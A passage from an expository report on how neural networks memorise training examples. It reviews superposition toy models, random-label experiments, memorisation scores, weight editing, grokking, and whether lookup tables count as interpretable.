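With about 5,000 training examples or more, five of the 10,000 features now form a pentagon, and the network largely ignores the rest. The five have a dimensionality somewhat below 2/5. Henighan and colleagues attribute this to the other 9,995 features, each of which adds a little to the denominator. The training examples no longer have separate directions. Most contain one of the five features or none, so their hidden points trace out the same pentagon.

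Between about 700 and 5,000 training examples, neither plot is orderly. As the dataset grows through this range, the loss on held-out examples rises before it falls, an effect known as double descent. Henighan and colleagues averaged over four random datasets of each size, so the rise is not peculiar to one dataset. It also occurs with more than two hidden dimensions, but disappears if weight decay is a hundred times stronger than usual.

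Henighan and colleagues published two replications by other researchers alongside their own results. Adam Jermyn found the same three regimes at different dataset sizes. The disorder began at about 100 examples instead of 700, and the generalising features appeared at 20,000 instead of 5,000. Between those sizes, the held-out loss reached 5,000, compared with about 1.01 in the original. Neither Jermyn nor the original team could find the cause. Marius Hobbhahn used a tenth as many features, made them less sparse, and still found double descent with very similar patterns of points. Double descent also appeared with other loss functions and with a ReLU in the hidden layer. The sequence of regimes therefore looks more robust than the dataset sizes at which they occur.

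Jermyn also tested two explanations of the switch to generalising features. The first was that weight decay keeps the weights too small for a polygon with many corners. If so, stronger weight decay should bring the switch forward, but it had no visible effect. The second was that the network can only tell features apart after each has appeared several times in different combinations. Jermyn varied how common the features were and found that the switch came once each had appeared roughly ten times. In the original setup, where a feature is active in one example out of a thousand, that takes about 10,000 examples, between the 5,000 of the original study and the 20,000 of the replication. The pattern was less clean in networks with more hidden dimensions.

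A network can also store examples and features side by side. Jermyn used a dataset of 30,000 examples, large enough for the network to learn generalising features, and included one example five times. That example took up one corner of the pentagon, replacing one of the five features. With more than five repeated examples, the network stored five of them and none of the features.

A rough calculation suggests how many copies this takes. If each of N features is active in a share p of examples, learning one feature improves the reconstruction in about pT places. Storing an example that occurs R times improves it in about RpN places, since the example has about pN active features. Storing the example is worth more when R exceeds T/N, however sparse the features are. In Jermyn's experiments with larger values of T/N, the number of copies needed was about 0.4 times T/N. With smaller values, the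 network needed more copies than the calculation predicts.

### Odd digits

Henighan and colleagues chose their set-up to make the effect as clear as possible, with examples of equal length and almost no overlap, and they call the resulting theory of memorisation naive. In a real network, a memorised example would probably also activate general features, which would lower its dimensionality. Chris Olah, one of the team, therefore changed the formula for a test on MNIST:

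D*ᵢ = the largest value, over all directions v, of (v · hᵢ)² / Σⱼ (v · hⱼ)²

This score uses the direction along which the example stands out most from all the others, rather than the example's own direction. Olah applied it to a network with one hidden layer of 512 neurons. Most training images had similar scores, but a few had much higher or lower ones. The highest were almost 100 times the typical value and tended to belong to strange-looking digits. In the comment published with the Henighan study, Olah is tempted to think that the network treats these images as special cases, but calls the evidence far from conclusive.

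The scores of all the images can't add up to more than the number of neurons. For 60,000 images and 512 neurons, the average is at most 0.0085. If the typical score is near that average, a score 100 times higher is close to the maximum of 1. That would mean some direction in the layer belongs almost entirely to one image.

Even so, a high score doesn't prove that training stored the image. A strange drawing is likely to produce strange activations in an untrained network too, so the test needs one for comparison. The score is also hard to compute. Hobbhahn obtained nearly the same results, but warned that the scores look interpretable even when the search for the best direction hasn't finished.

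### Early and late layers

Random-label experiments are a more direct test, because the network in them is a classifier. Researchers found early on that such a network doesn't treat the images as unrelated items, as a plain list would.

In 2017, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues trained an MLP 100 times, each time from a different random start and for a single pass over the data, and counted how often it misclassified each of 1,000 examples (*A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*). When they replaced the images with noise, the counts varied about as much as coin tosses would, so no example was harder than another. When they used real images with random labels, the counts varied more. Some images were reliably easier, which suggests that the network was using patterns they had in common.

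Arpit and colleagues also mixed true and random labels in one dataset. Accuracy on held-out images peaked before the network had fitted most of its training set, then fell. The network had learned the regularities before the arbitrary labels. They also measured how strongly each training example affected the loss later in training. Only some examples had a large effect when the data were real, but nearly all did when the data were random, as one would expect if the network has to store each random example individually.

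In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020) identified some of what the images contribute to the trained weights. They proved that when the inputs come from a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution and the labels are random, the first-layer weights end up varying along the inputs' principal components, the directions in which the inputs vary most. The proof uses symmetry. Neither the random labels nor the random starting weights have a preferred direction, so any preferred direction in the trained weights must come from the inputs. They found approximately the same alignment in networks trained on CIFAR-10.

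This alignment is useful for other tasks. Maennel and colleagues trained a network on 20,000 CIFAR-10 images with random labels and then on 25,000 different images. With suitable settings, it learned the new set faster than a network that started from scratch, whether the new labels were true or random. In a small network, they reproduced the gain without any training on random labels by drawing the first-layer weights at random from a distribution with the same principal components. The early layers therefore seem to store general image statistics rather than particular images. In later layers, neurons became specialised and responded to fewer held-out images. In some settings, many of them then stopped activating when the task changed, which slowed training.

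The stored labels also appeared near the output in other experiments. In *DNN or k-NN*, Cohen, Giryes and Sapiro (2018) fitted simple classifiers to each layer's activations in a network trained on random labels. They found signs of memorisation only in the last layers.

Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026), in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, looked for the same thing in an image transformer they trained on ImageNet with its true labels. They also gave every training image a random label and trained a single extra layer to predict it from the network's activations. Only the extra layer learned from the random labels, so those labels could not influence the network itself. By the end of training, the extra layer correctly predicted about 70% of the random labels from the network's final activations, but almost none from the activations after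 the first block of layers.

The first block has plenty of information about each image, but a single layer can't use it to pick out individual images. Later blocks put the activations in a form that lets it do so. The extra layer failed when Becker and colleagues attached it to a network with random weights, so training must have created that form. This fits the idea that images have more or less separate directions in late layers, but it doesn't show that the network uses those directions for its own answers. Shi and colleagues rank this kind of evidence low because showing that a network uses a feature requires changing the feature and observing what happens to the output.

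### Answers to new images

When an input isn't in a list of memorised examples, using the most common label among the k most similar entries is more sensible than printing a default answer. This method is called k-nearest neighbours. If a memorising network did the same, we could describe its behaviour on every input in one sentence, as long as we knew how it measures similarity.

Cohen and colleagues tested this with k = 30, measuring similarity by the activations just before the output layer. For deep networks trained on true labels, the vote gave almost the same answers as the network, even on held-out images. For networks trained on random labels, the answers diverged on held-out images as soon as the network had fitted its training set. The networks therefore behaved like nearest-neighbour classifiers only when they generalised. A vote among 30 images is not quite a lookup, though, so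 comparing the network with the single nearest image would be a stricter test.

A nearest-neighbour classifier also has only one form once we fix the data, k and the similarity measure. Gu and Tresp (2019), in *Neural Network Memorization Dissection*, asked whether the same is true of networks. They used an image generator to find pictures that one network assigned very strongly to a given class, then showed them to another network. Networks trained on true labels responded almost identically, even if they differed in size or design. Networks trained on random labels responded very differently, even when they differed only in their random starting weights.

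Attri and Guth confirmed this on ordinary held-out photographs with twenty networks trained on the same random labels. The networks disagreed more as training went on. Over many random starts, a given photograph received each of the ten labels about equally often. Attri and Guth also trained twenty networks on images made of random pixels. On new images of this kind, the networks disagreed about as much as if each had picked its top label at random. With photographs, the disagreement stayed somewhat lower.

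The twenty networks give different answers, so they can't all be using the label of the closest training image by the same measure of closeness. Each network could still have its own measure, determined partly by its random starting weights. Cohen and colleagues' result makes that less likely for the most obvious measure, distance in the last hidden layer.

### How often a network has to see each image

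To test whether networks store examples independently, Attri and Guth also measured how long memorisation takes. They trained networks of the same size on 3,125 to 50,000 images and counted the passes through the dataset, each showing every image once, until training accuracy reached 95%.

If the network stored every example independently, that number would not depend on how many other examples there are. If examples competed for room, it would rise with the size of the dataset. In fact it fell, approximately following the formula

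t₉₅ = a + b/n

where n is the number of images. The constant a is the number of passes that an extremely large dataset would need. It differed between conditions, but b was always between 72,000 and 78,000. The table gives a for each condition and the number of passes that the formula predicts with b = 75,000.

| Condition | a | Passes for 3,125 images | Passes for 50,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
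| True labels | 10.3 | 34.3 | 11.8 |
| Random labels | 34.7 | 58.7 | 36.2 |
| Random pixels | 29.4 | 53.4 | 30.9 |

For random labels and 3,125 images, b/n is 75,000/3,125 = 24, which gives 34.7 + 24 = 58.7 passes through the training set. With 50,000 images, sixteen times as many, b/n falls to 1.5 and the network needs about 36 passes.

With true labels, adding images reduces the number of times the network has to see each one, because one picture of a frog helps with the next. The same happens with random labels, even though the added images carry no information about the labels of the others. Photographs share edges and textures, and Maennel and colleagues' results suggest how a network could benefit from that. The effect also appears with random pixels, which have no such structure. So the network does not simply store each example separately, unaffected by the rest.

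Examples do compete for capacity in another sense, because memorising more of them takes a larger network. The smallest width at which a network could memorise n random labels grew roughly as n to the power 0.4. The number of weights rises with about the square of the width, so the number needed grew almost in proportion to n, much as one would expect from the number of bits in the labels.

Attri and Guth do not know why unrelated examples help one another. They suggest checking whether different examples tend to push the weights in the same direction during training. The effect depends on the training settings. When they increased the batch size and learning rate along with the dataset, the effect remained for random labels but disappeared for random pixels at the larger dataset sizes. With random pixels, networks trained on 12,500 or more images also did not finish memorising them within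 100 passes.

The formula is also consistent with a more mundane explanation. Multiplying it by n gives the total number of image views during training, an + b. For random labels, that is about 35 views per image plus a fixed 75,000. With 108 images in each batch, 75,000 views amount to about 700 updates. Training might therefore begin with a start-up phase of about 700 updates that all the examples share, whatever the size of the dataset. A larger dataset would get through this phase in fewer passes. After it, each image would need the same number of views, as it would if the network stored the images as separate entries.

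Gu and Tresp found that accuracy on random labels hardly moved for several passes and then rose quickly. They saw no such slow start with true labels, but b is about the same in all three of Attri and Guth's conditions. If there is a start-up phase, it must therefore involve something that every kind of training requires, such as moving the weights away from their starting values.

We can't settle this from the data, because Attri and Guth trained only one network for each combination of settings and present the formula as a description of their measurements, not a law. Results from Arpit and colleagues in 2017 point the other way: their networks needed more passes as the dataset grew, especially when it contained noise. They used MLPs on MNIST, while Attri and Guth used convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with a different training recipe, and any of these differences could explain the different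 results.

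## Does a perfect fit on real labels mean that the network only memorised?

A network that fits random labels must have memorised them, but it's harder to tell whether a network that fits real labels has done the same. When it correctly labels a photograph of a frog, it may be using what it learned from other frogs, or it may have stored that one photograph. Most networks trained on real data do both, so we need to find out how much they memorise and which examples.

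### Training with and without an example

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, proposed a way to measure this for a single example. Train a network many times on the full dataset, each time from a new random start, and count how often it gets example i right. Then take example i out of the dataset, train many times again, and count again. The memorisation score is the difference:

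mem(i) = P(correct on i, trained with i) − P(correct on i, trained without i)

Suppose we train 100 networks with a particular image and 100 without it. If the image is a typical photograph of a frog, all 100 networks that trained on it might classify it correctly, along with 97 of the others, so its score is 1.00 − 0.97 = 0.03. For a frog half hidden behind wet glass, the counts might be 100 and 20, which gives a score of 0.80. If a frog is mislabelled "truck", networks will predict that label only if they trained on the mislabelled image, so its score will be close to 1.

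Example i is held out for a network trained without it, so the average score over a dataset equals, in expectation, the gap between training and held-out accuracy. Zhang and colleagues trained several networks on the true CIFAR-10 labels. The gap was about 14 percentage points for the small Inception network and about 49 for the MLP with one hidden layer, so their average scores should be about 0.14 and 0.49. Both networks fit every training image, but the MLP's fit depended much more on each image being in its training set.

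The score measures how much the program's answer on an example depends on that example, which isn't quite the same as whether the program stores it. The list program, for instance, prints "square" when it finds no match. If we delete a triangle from its list, it gets that triangle wrong, so the triangle scores 1. If we delete a square, it still prints "square", so the square scores 0, even though the program stored both in the same way. Duplicates cause a similar problem, because deleting one copy doesn't change the answer while the other remains.

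Measuring the score directly for 50,000 examples would take millions of training runs. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, instead trained thousands of networks, each on a random 70% of the dataset. With 4,000 networks, about 2,800 are trained on any given image and 1,200 are not, so the same networks can be used to score every image. These scores are for training on 70% of the data. Even this method takes so much computation that later work, such as *Generalization in Neural Networks Through the Lens of Magnitude Potential* (2026), reuses the published scores to test measures that need less.

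On ImageNet, about 32% of the training images had a memorisation score of 0.3 or more. On CIFAR-100, 18,099 of the 50,000 training images (36%) scored above 0.25. Few images had high scores on MNIST, where the digits vary little and each class has thousands of examples. Images with scores near 0 looked typical of their class, while those with scores near 1 were unusual, ambiguous or mislabelled. So the networks trained on ImageNet and CIFAR-100 had memorised a substantial minority of their training images, but could have labelled most of the others correctly without training on them.

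### Why storing rare examples can help

Memorised images can help a network classify images it has not seen. When Feldman and Zhang removed the 32% of ImageNet images with the highest memorisation scores, held-out accuracy fell by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with about 2.6 when they removed the same number of random images.

Feldman had already given a reason to expect this. Suppose each class consists of many small groups, such as one species of bird seen from one angle, and a network can't recognise a group until it has trained on a member. In a dataset of n images, some groups will appear exactly once. If such a group makes up about 1/n of all images, storing its one example lets the network recognise later members and lowers the error by about 1/n. If the group is far rarer than that, storing its example gains almost nothing. A single example isn't enough to determine which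 kind of group it came from, so a network can't store the useful examples without also storing the nearly useless ones.

Memorising can be useful even for some mislabelled examples. If an image is the only one of its group, its label is the best evidence available, although it may be wrong. If the group has many other members, the network can learn the right label from them, and memorising the wrong one can do harm.

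How much this matters depends on how many images belong to rare groups. Feldman worked out a case with 50,000 groups and 50,000 examples, where the frequency of the i-th most common group is proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the examples are then the only one from their group. Each of these examples that a learner fails to fit adds at least 0.47/n to its expected error, where n is the number of examples. If it fits none of them, its error is about 7 percentage points higher than that of the best possible learner, which is about 15% when there are ten equally common classes.

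If the argument is right, many memorised training images should also each help the network classify one or two particular held-out images, and little else. Feldman and Zhang tested this by looking for pairs of images from the same class in which the training image had a memorisation score of at least 0.25 and its presence in the training set raised the chance of classifying the held-out image correctly by at least 0.15.

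| Dataset | Pairs | Held-out images in a pair | Share of held-out images | Helped by only one training image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 35 | 33 | 0.33% | 31 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,015 | 888 | 8.88% | 774 |
| ImageNet | 1,641 | 1,462 | 2.92% | 1,298 |

They then removed the training images in the CIFAR-100 pairs and trained again. Accuracy on the 888 held-out images in those pairs fell from 72% to 45%. Overall accuracy fell by 2.54 points, and the 888 images accounted for 2.38 of those points, so the removed training images had helped almost only with the held-out images they were paired with.

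Some of the effect comes from how people collected the datasets. When a training image raised the chance of classifying a test image correctly by more than 0.4, the two images were nearly always near-duplicates or shots from one series. But more than 80% of the pairs were below that level, and most of those showed different scenes that looked alike. A survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), reports that tests on language tasks also support the theory, but that it is unclear how closely the theoretical settings resemble typical datasets.

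### Suppressing memorisation during training

If storing rare examples helps a network, preventing it from storing them should make it perform worse when the data are sparse. Becker and colleagues tested this with the extra layer they had trained to predict a random label for each image. In the earlier experiments, this layer didn't affect the network's weights. Now they added a penalty that changed those weights whenever the layer predicted a random label correctly. This pushed the network towards activations from which the layer couldn't identify individual images.

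On ImageNet, the penalty lowered training accuracy and raised held-out accuracy by 1.5 points, to 68.5%. On CIFAR-100, training accuracy stayed the same and held-out accuracy fell. The difference seems to come from the amount of data. When Becker and colleagues trained on smaller fractions of ImageNet, the benefit disappeared, and on a version of ImageNet with few images in many classes, the network could no longer predict the rare classes. The penalty helped a good deal when they added wrong labels, which can only mislead the network, to ImageNet. We would expect all of these results from Feldman's argument.

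The amount of memorisation the penalty removed is less clear. When Becker and colleagues applied it only to the last of twelve layers, random labels became easier to predict from layers 2 to 6. Some of the image-specific processing had apparently moved to layers without the penalty. When they applied it to every layer, random labels became hard to predict everywhere, but held-out accuracy no longer improved.

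Random-label accuracy measures how well the extra layer can distinguish images by their activations, whereas Feldman's score measures whether the network needed to train on an image to classify it correctly. A typical image of a frog can have distinctive activations and still have a Feldman score near 0, so a random-label accuracy of 70% doesn't mean that the network memorised the true labels of 70% of its images.

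Feldman and Zhang saw how much the earlier layers matter when they tried to save time by retraining only the last one. They trained one network on all of CIFAR-100, kept everything but its last layer, and fitted 4,000 new last layers to random subsets of the images. Only 38 images had a memorisation score above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained the whole network. The earlier layers had already been trained on every image and placed the unusual ones close to others of the same class, so the last layer had little left to memorise.

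### Cutting stored labels out of the weights

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025), Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues tried to remove memorised labels from a network after training. They gave random labels to 10% of the training images in ImageNet, then trained an image transformer with 86 million weights on the dataset. They therefore knew which images the network could classify using rules and which labels it had to memorise.

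Their method uses the curvature of the loss, which is the network's error as a function of its weights. If a small change to the weights in some direction makes the error rise steeply, the curvature in that direction is high. Merullo and colleagues split each weight matrix W into simple components:

W = Σ Cᵢⱼ uᵢvⱼᵀ

Each component responds to one pattern of inputs, vⱼ, and produces one pattern of outputs, uᵢ, with strength Cᵢⱼ. To estimate a component's curvature, they multiplied how strongly vⱼ occurs in the matrix's inputs by how strongly the loss responds to changes along uᵢ, each averaged over 10,000 images. They kept the highest-curvature components that together made up 75% of the total curvature and set the rest to zero. They did this to the MLP layers in the first and last blocks of the network.

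Memorised labels tend to depend on directions whose curvature is low when averaged over all the images. For a single memorised image, the curvature is high, because a small change to the weights can destroy the stored answer. But each such image depends on its own directions. Suppose one direction has a curvature of 100 for one image and 0 for the other 9,999, while another has a curvature of 1 for every image. The first then has an average curvature of 0.01 and the second has an average of 1. Directions that many images share therefore have higher average curvature.

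The table gives the results as percentages. For comparison, Merullo and colleagues also tried a standard method that keeps the strongest components of each matrix and ignores curvature.

| Network | Mislabelled images: gives the stored label | Mislabelled images: gives the true label | Accuracy on held-out images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 81.6 | 10.5 | 67.0 |
| Strongest components kept | 3.5 | 58.9 | 67.8 |
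| High-curvature components kept | 3.5 | 66.5 | 71.7 |

Both edits removed nearly all the stored labels, so curvature isn't essential for removing them, but the edit that used curvature preserved more of the general rule. Merullo and colleagues had to know which labels were memorised to choose which layers to edit, so the method doesn't yet find memorisation on its own.

Low curvature is also not a reliable sign of memorisation. When Merullo and colleagues applied the same method to OLMo-2, a language model with 7 billion weights, the share of memorised passages that it recited exactly fell from 99.9% to 3.4%. Its scores on logical reasoning hardly changed, but it kept only 66% to 74% of its score on arithmetic. The model may have memorised sums, or exact calculation may use precise machinery that few other tasks need. The researchers can't tell which, and they don't claim that the memories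 are permanently removed, since further training may bring them back.

The image experiment is also limited, because the stored labels were random and losing them could only help. An edit that removes everything rare might remove the exceptions that Feldman considers useful too, which are unusual images with correct labels.

### Exceptions that depend on the rule

After the edit, the network gave two thirds of the mislabelled images their true labels, which it had never seen for those images, so it must still have had most of what it needed to classify them properly. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) used small transformers and tasks with known rules to study how a stored answer and a rule can coexist like this.

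In one task, the network learned to add two four-digit numbers from 40,000 examples, 5% of which had a wrong answer. Every digit of the wrong answer differed from the correct one, so the network couldn't get any of it by adding. Du and colleagues concentrated on the first digit. After 4,000 training steps, the network gave the correct answer to nearly all the problems that had wrong answers in the training data. After about 5,000 steps it began to memorise the wrong answers, and by the end it reproduced nearly all of them while still adding new numbers almost perfectly.

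Du and colleagues then applied the network's final output step to the activations of earlier layers, to see what it would answer if it stopped there. On corrupted problems, layer 2 gave the correct digit about 50% of the time and the memorised digit about 10% of the time. Layer 3, the last layer, gave the correct digit about 0% of the time and the memorised digit about 100% of the time. The network was still working out the correct answer and then replacing it with the memorised one.

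A second task shows that the stored answers partly depend on this work. The network learned facts about invented people and answered questions such as "Who is the crush of Adam's mentor?" Reasoning out the answer requires identifying the mentor first, whereas a stored answer can be looked up from the wording of the question alone. Yet when Du and colleagues erased the mentor's identity from the activations, the memorised wrong answers became much less likely, though the drop was smaller than for correct answers to new questions.

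Du and colleagues traced the change to single neurons in the addition network. One training example was 3536 + 4028 = 6108 (the correct sum is 7564). Before memorisation, one neuron responded strongly to sums between 2,000 and 4,000 and between 7,000 and 9,000, and its output for this problem was 2.07. After memorisation, its output for this problem fell to 0.18, though its responses to most other problems changed little. When the researchers restored the earlier activations in the higher layers, the network no longer gave most of its memorised answers, and its accuracy on new sums rose to 100%.

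They conclude that the network combines many partial cues from the input and from its own intermediate results, rather than looking up stored answers by a key. Part of their evidence is that disabling important components weakened the stored answers only moderately. A lookup with several redundant keys would also survive that, so the neuron measurements are more convincing. The networks were small, and they learned the tasks' exact rules before they memorised anything. A network that classifies photographs may have no exact rule to modify.

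### Exceptions added to the rule

Nothing forces a network to mix its exceptions with its rule in this way. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, describe a network that keeps the two apart, using four ReLU neurons for each exception. For an exception at position a on a line, these neurons compute

bump(x) = [max(0, x − a + ℓ) − max(0, x − a) − max(0, x − a − ℓ) + max(0, x − a − 2ℓ)] / ℓ

This function is 1 between a and a + ℓ, slopes down to 0 over a distance ℓ on each side, and is 0 everywhere else. To correct the rule's output at a, we multiply it by the correction we need and add the result to the rule.

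Suppose a classifier labels a number "large" if the score x − 2 is positive and "small" otherwise, but the dataset contains the number 3 with the label "small". The rule gives 3 a score of 1, so a correction of −2 is enough to change its output to "small". With a = 3 and ℓ = 0.1, the result is as follows.

| Input | Score from the rule | Correction | Total | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | large |
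| 2.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | large |
| 3 | 1 | −2 | −1 | small |
| 3.1 | 1.1 | −2 | −0.9 | small |
| 3.2 | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 | large |
| 3.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | large |

The classifier now fits the exception, and its output has changed only for inputs between about 2.95 and 3.14. We can make that interval as narrow as we like by reducing ℓ. We can also undo this change by deleting the four neurons that fit the exception.

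For inputs with many coordinates, Madhow and Wang place the bumps along the first coordinate alone, so each bump must be narrow enough to miss every other training example. If the first coordinate is spread evenly between 0 and 1, their formula for 50,000 examples gives ℓ ≈ 1.3 × 10⁻¹² for a 99% chance that all the bumps do this. Even with 5,000 exceptions, the chance that a new input lands on a bump would be at most about 2 in 100 million, so the network would fit every wrong label and still follow the rule practically everywhere else.

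The construction adds a modest number of neurons, 422 per layer for 5,000 exceptions, ten output scores and 50 layers. But the weights have to be enormous because the correction is divided by ℓ. And a coordinate with few possible values, such as the brightness of one pixel, wouldn't separate the examples.

Madhow and Wang use the construction in a proof about networks with weights picked at random from all the settings that fit the data. If a small network can express the true rule, most of these settings generalise, and this still holds with a limited number of wrong labels. Madhow and Wang don't expect the chosen network to contain the construction's bumps, and Du and colleagues' networks had modified existing neurons instead. But the construction does prove that fitting wrong labels perfectly need not interfere with a rule.

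### Generalising from small lookup tables

In the examples so far, the general rule was distinct from the stored examples, even where a network mixed them together. In *Learning and Memorization*, Chatterjee (2018) asked whether a program that only memorised could generalise. One task was to tell the handwritten digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, using MNIST images with every pixel reduced to black or white. A single lookup table for 784 such pixels would need 2⁷⁸⁴ rows. With 60,000 training images, nearly all the rows would be empty, so the table's answers to new images would be guesses.

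Chatterjee instead built a network of small tables, with five layers of 1,024 tables each and a final table for the answer. Each table in the first layer takes k randomly chosen pixels as input, and each later table takes the outputs of k random tables in the previous layer. A table has one row for every pattern of k zeros and ones. To train a table, the program counts how many training images of each class produce each row's pattern. The table then outputs the more common class for that pattern, or a random one if there is a tie. For example, if 22 low digits and 8 high digits produce the pattern 01, the table outputs "low" for 01. Once the program has trained one layer, it uses that layer's outputs to train the next. It uses no gradient descent and no measure of similarity.

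With k = 8, the network got 89% of the training images and 87% of the held-out ones right, where guessing gives about 50%. The table shows the accuracies, in per cent, when Chatterjee varied k. The number of images per row is 60,000 divided by the number of rows.

| k | Rows per table | Images per row | True labels: training | True labels: held-out | Random labels: training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
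| 4 | 16 | 3,750 | 81 | 81 | 53 |
| 8 | 256 | 234 | 89 | 87 | 60 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 15 | 99 | 90 | 82 |
| 14 | 16,384 | 3.7 | 100 | 83 | 92 |
| 16 | 65,536 | 0.9 | 100 | 66 | 98 |

This probably works because hundreds of images share each row of a small table, so the row records what is usually true of a fragment of an image. New images contain the same fragments. When the tables are large, many rows hold one image or none, and the network becomes more like the single giant table. Depth also helps, because each layer combines the outputs of the one before. With k = 8, the average accuracy of the tables rose from about 61% in the first layer to about 88% in the fifth.

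At k = 12, the same design fits 82% of random labels and, when trained on real labels, classifies 90% of new images correctly. Zhang and colleagues had been surprised to find this combination in neural networks. Random labels were also harder than real ones to fit with this design, so the same difference in neural networks can't show that they stop memorising when the labels are real.

By this report's definition, a row shared by 234 images is a statistic and not a memory of any of them, so the network with small tables is mostly generalising. But each table is still a lookup table, and nobody gave the program a rule about the shapes of digits. Whether a program generalises therefore depends on what it stores and how it retrieves it.

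The nearest-neighbour method, as used here, gives each image the label of the single most similar training image. On Chatterjee's digit task, it got 100% of the training images and 97% of the held-out ones right. The gap is only 3 points, so its average memorisation score should be about 0.03, even though it stores the entire dataset. If we delete one image, a similar one usually supplies the same label.

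Chatterjee's lookup-table networks are clearly less accurate than convolutional networks. A convolutional network reached 98% on the digits. On a similar task with CIFAR-10 images, the lookup tables reached 63% and a convolutional network reached 71%. The experiment shows that networks of small lookup tables can generalise, but it doesn't show that neural networks work this way.

### From memorising to a rule

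A network can also memorise its training set at first and follow a rule later. In what researchers call grokking, a network fits its training set while doing no better than chance on new examples, and then, after much more training, suddenly gets the new examples right as well.

In *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?*, Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2023) trained a small MLP on 1,200 strings of thirty zeros and ones. The label depended only on whether the first three digits contained an odd number of ones, but the other 27 digits made it possible to tell the training strings apart. At first the network used all thirty digits and memorised the strings. Later it came to rely on the first three alone, and its accuracy on new strings jumped to 100%.

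Weight decay, the penalty on large weights, drove the change. Memorising took many large weights and the rule needed only a few, so removing the weights on the irrelevant digits lowered the penalty. Most of these weights shrank gradually, but accuracy on new strings rose abruptly, and only when the last of them disappeared. Training accuracy didn't reflect any of this because it was already perfect.

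Grokking depends on the training settings. With too little weight decay, the network never stops memorising. With somewhat more than grokking requires, it learns the rule from the start, and with far too much, it learns nothing. Pearce and colleagues also trained small networks to add numbers that wrap around at a fixed value, like hours on a clock. Under some settings, a network began to generalise, switched to memorising, and then generalised again.

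## Which meanings of "interpretable" does a lookup table satisfy?

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, found that papers regularly call models interpretable without saying what that means, and that the definitions on offer describe several distinct properties. He concluded that anyone who calls a model interpretable should first define the term. What each definition implies for memorisation is easiest to see with an explicit lookup table, with no neural network involved.

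A lookup table for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, has one row for each of the 60,000 training images. Each row holds the image's 784 pixel values and its label, so the table contains 47,040,000 pixel values. The program that uses the table works like the list program for triangles and squares, with 0 as its default answer.

### Working through the table by hand

Lipton uses "transparency" to mean an understanding of how a model works. His strictest version of it is simulatability, which requires that a person can take the input and the model's numbers and work through every step to the prediction in reasonable time. He points out that simulatability can refer to the size of the whole model or to the length of one calculation. A decision tree, for example, is a set of questions in which each answer determines the next question. A tree with 4,095 questions may need only 12 of them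 for any one input, so a single prediction is easy to follow even if nobody can keep the whole tree in mind.

The two differ greatly for the table. Suppose we sort the rows like words in a dictionary, by the first pixel, then the second, and so on. To find an image, a person compares it with the middle row, discards the half that can't contain it, and repeats with the remaining half. Sixteen comparisons are enough for 60,000 rows, and each involves at most 784 pixels.

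| Task | Pixel values to read | Time at one per second |
|---|---|---|
| Compare an image with one row | at most 784 | 13 minutes |
| Find the label of one image | at most 12,544 | 3.5 hours |
| Read the whole table | 47,040,000 | 544 days |

Reading for an afternoon is arguably reasonable, but reading for a year and a half without sleep is not. Even after finishing, the reader would not have the whole table in mind. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) cites the psychological finding that people can handle about seven items at once, give or take two. The table is therefore simulatable if that means a person can follow one calculation, but not if it means a person can hold the whole model in mind. The four-row table from the counting and difference networks would be simulatable in both senses. Lipton similarly argues that a long enough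 list of rules, which people tend to call interpretable, can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

### The parts, the training and the explanation afterwards

A model is decomposable, in Lipton's terms, if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. In a medical decision tree, one branch point might stand for all patients with a diastolic blood pressure over 150. The lookup table does well on this test because each row gives the label of one particular picture, and the only calculation is comparing numbers.

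A row also keeps its meaning whatever the other rows contain. The weights of a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results, lack this property. In Lipton's example, a model of flu risk may give vaccination a positive or negative weight, depending on whether the model also accounts for old age or a weak immune system.

Decomposability also requires meaningful inputs. Lipton accepts raw inputs such as pixels, but Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, point out that a single pixel, unlike a patient's age, is of no use on its own. This matters little for MNIST, because people can view each row as a picture. If each row instead held 784 medical measurements, deleting the column headings would not affect the program, but nobody could tell what any number meant, so the table would no longer be decomposable.

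Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. Mathematicians can prove that training a linear model leads to a unique solution, even on data nobody has collected yet. Lipton saw no comparable guarantee for deep networks. Training the table just means copying the examples into it and sorting them. This always finishes, produces the same table, and gives 100% training accuracy unless two identical images have different labels. We can also prove that the program will print 0 for every new image. The table is therefore algorithmically transparent, even though its training procedure is useless.

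Lipton's other category is post-hoc interpretability, which covers any useful information people can get from a trained model, even if it doesn't reveal how the model works. One common method is to point to similar examples, as when a doctor learns that a tumour looks malignant because it resembles certain earlier tumours. For an image of a 7 that is stored in the table, the most similar example is the image itself, so the explanation is only that the table labels this image a 7.

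Mapping which pixels affect the answer most doesn't help either. If we change any pixel of a stored 7, the match fails and the program prints 0, unless the altered picture is also in the table. Every pixel therefore matters equally, including the blank ones in the corners.

Lipton thinks anyone offering a post-hoc explanation should state its objective and show that the explanation achieves it. A lookup table's explanation meets this standard if the objective is to find the source of a wrong answer, because it identifies the faulty row, but not if the objective is to learn how a 7 differs from a 1.

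### The case for yes

Anyone who wants to know why the program printed 7 can find the row responsible, look at its image and correct the label if it is wrong. They also know in advance that the correction will not change the output for any other image.

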